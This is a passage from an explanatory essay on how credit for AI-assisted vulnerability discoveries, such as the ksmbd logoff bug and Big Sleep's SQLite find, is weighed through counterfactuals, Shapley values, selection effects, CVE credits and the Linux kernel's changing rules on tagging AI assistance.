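| Copy Fail, 2026 | Theori's researchers | Taeyang Lee | Xint Code | Theori, with a working demonstration; unknown whether a person or the tool wrote it | Theori; author unknown |

For the logoff bug, another person could have chosen the same code as Heelan, because a network server inside the kernel is an obvious target. His ability to check the report would have been harder to replace, and someone without it might have run the same query and thrown the answer away.

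People would probably have found the bug eventually without o3, because several were working on the same code. In March 2025, the ksmbd developers fixed a use-after-free in session handling that Norbert Szetei of the security company Doyensec had reported. That bug also involved a second connection joining a session.

An earlier fix in the kernel's commit log, for a race between session logoff and session setup, came even closer. The developers had learned of the race through the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers. To fix it, ksmbd's maintainer added a lock to the logoff handler and a reference count to the session. Neither protects the user object, and o3 later identified this limitation of the reference count.

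People had already searched this handler for this type of bug, so someone would probably have returned to it. But the person who reported the earlier race and the developer who fixed it apparently both overlooked the user object. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reported a closely related gap in the same handler, so a newer model might well have found the logoff bug by then. o3 probably brought the discovery forward by months, or perhaps a year or more.

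Big Sleep's 2024 discovery depended less on the particular clue, a seed commit only loosely related to the bug. Other commits might have led the agent to the same table. The choice of SQLite and the debug build probably mattered more. Without the agent, the bug might have reached a release, but a developer or a suitable fuzzer could have found it soon afterwards because such a short query triggers it.

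If attackers were preparing to use CVE-2025-6965, as Google says, somebody had already found the flaw without Big Sleep. Credit therefore depends on what helped Google find it in time. The analysts' lead gave Google its reason to look for this flaw just then, and Joyce's remark suggests that a person could have done the work without the agent, but too slowly.

Copy Fail had gone unnoticed for almost nine years, which makes it less likely that someone else was about to find it. Lee might have found it by following up his own observation by hand. Nobody has shown whether Xint Code could have found it without that observation. Six other models at first missed the flaw even when given nearly the same hint.

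By 2026, another AI tool could often have found the same bug. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, several researchers using AI regularly find the same bug at about the same time, "often on the same day". This describes the security team's general experience, not these four cases, but it suggests that finding a bug now depends less on any one researcher or model.

### Why the shares don't add up

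The counterfactual test measures how much a contributor mattered, which is not quite the same as who made the discovery. If two researchers independently find a bug on the same day, both have discovered it, even though removing either one would change almost nothing.

The opposite problem arises when a discovery needs both an expert and a model. Suppose the chance of finding a certain flaw within a year is 5% with neither, 20% with the expert alone, 10% with the model alone and 90% with both. Removing the model lowers the chance by 70 percentage points, and removing the expert lowers it by 80. These drops add up to 150 points, although the expert and the model together raised the chance by only 85.

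The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It takes the gain from adding each contributor and averages it over the two possible orders, expert first or model first:

expert = ((20 − 5) + (90 − 10)) / 2 = 47.5 points

model = ((10 − 5) + (90 − 20)) / 2 = 37.5 points

These add up to 85, so the expert would get 56% of the credit and the model 44%. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for any of the four cases, so any precise division of credit for these finds is a guess. Measuring them would take many runs with and without the expert's help, and also searches by experts without a model.

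### What one success says about ability

A model can deserve credit for finding a bug without being good at finding bugs. Someone who finds a lost ring after searching a hundred fields has still found it, but we can't conclude that they would find a ring in the next field.

How much credit a model deserves depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of only 0.1% has a 95% chance of at least one success in 2,995 runs. Google published one successful run for Big Sleep's 2024 find but not the total number of runs, so the model's contribution is hard to judge.

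Selection can also happen when every researcher is honest. Suppose 200 people each try a model on a program they know, and each has a 1% chance of finding a new bug. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Anyone who succeeds has a good reason to write about it, while most of the others probably never mention their attempts. Heelan reported his failed runs, so readers can allow for them, but readers can't count the people who tried something similar and found nothing.

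Carlini's NFS flaw was also a selected example, which he chose because it was unusually subtle. In this case, selection may have made the model seem to have found fewer bugs than it had. According to bazzargh, Carlini had so far reported only a handful of his findings, and Anthropic had written of more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities across various programs.

If an expert gives a model nearly the whole answer, the model deserves little credit for finding the vulnerability, but it might have managed with much less help. Only runs without that help can show whether it would have.

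### How the official records assign credit

CVE records can include credits, with separate labels for finders, people who report flaws, and tools. The record for CVE-2025-6965 names a Google employee as the finder "with assistance from" Big Sleep. OSV's copy of the record for the logoff bug lists no credits, so a reader would learn of o3's part only by following the record's links to Heelan's post and the Hacker News discussion.

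Each Linux kernel commit message ends with tags, short lines that name the people involved. "Reported-by" names the person who reported the bug. The person who wrote the change and the developers who pass it on each add a "Signed-off-by" tag to vouch that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

Heelan is listed as the author of the fix for CVE-2025-37899. The commit message has his Signed-off-by line, followed by Namjae Jeon's approval and a sign-off by Steve French, who committed the fix. The message has no Reported-by line and doesn't mention o3.

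Under the kernel's rules for security bugs, a reporter who also writes the fix needs only a Signed-off-by line and receives credit for both finding and fixing the bug, so the missing line doesn't mean that Heelan was hiding anything. When Jeon wrote the fix for Heelan's earlier bug, he added a Reported-by line with Heelan's name. Heelan therefore receives credit for both finds in the records, although, as far as he has said, a model had a large part in only one of them.

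In April 2025, the Linux kernel had no rule yet on naming AI tools. According to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), the idea took shape that July, and the first guidance was added to the documentation in early 2026. The original version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the tool's name and the model's version.

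In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed reducing this to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated the proposal, which calls the model names free advertising with little or no useful information. At least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches. In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that contributors could also state what the model had done, for example "LLM [triage, tests]". This would be much more useful than the model's name for dividing credit. The kernel project adopted the shorter tag without this addition.

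Few people used the tag. LinuxStans reports that the news site LWN found it on 1,884 of 18,533 changes for version 7.3, about 10%. The kernel developer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some didn't know the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

On 8 October 2026, senior kernel developers agreed at an annual meeting to drop the tag. Laurent Pinchart wanted to replace it with another form of required disclosure. He argued that with a rule, people know what the project expects, even if some ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

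In mid-October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* described the tag's removal as supported but not yet merged. The latest version of the kernel's page no longer contains the tag. The kernel's separate guidance on generated content was to stay in place, though, and attendees at the meeting suggested that contributors use a patch's accompanying message to explain how they made it.

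An AI agent still may not sign off on a change or send a report itself. A person has to review the code and take full responsibility for it. Kernel credit therefore also records who is responsible for mistakes, and a model can't take that responsibility. This is a sensible reason to name Heelan on the logoff fix, but it means the tags don't reliably show how much of the discovery was his.

If Heelan sent the same fix today, he would again need only his own Signed-off-by line. But because a model helped him identify the bug, he would have to treat it as public from the start. The kernel's rules also require a security report to include a way to reproduce the problem, and he has not published one for the logoff bug.
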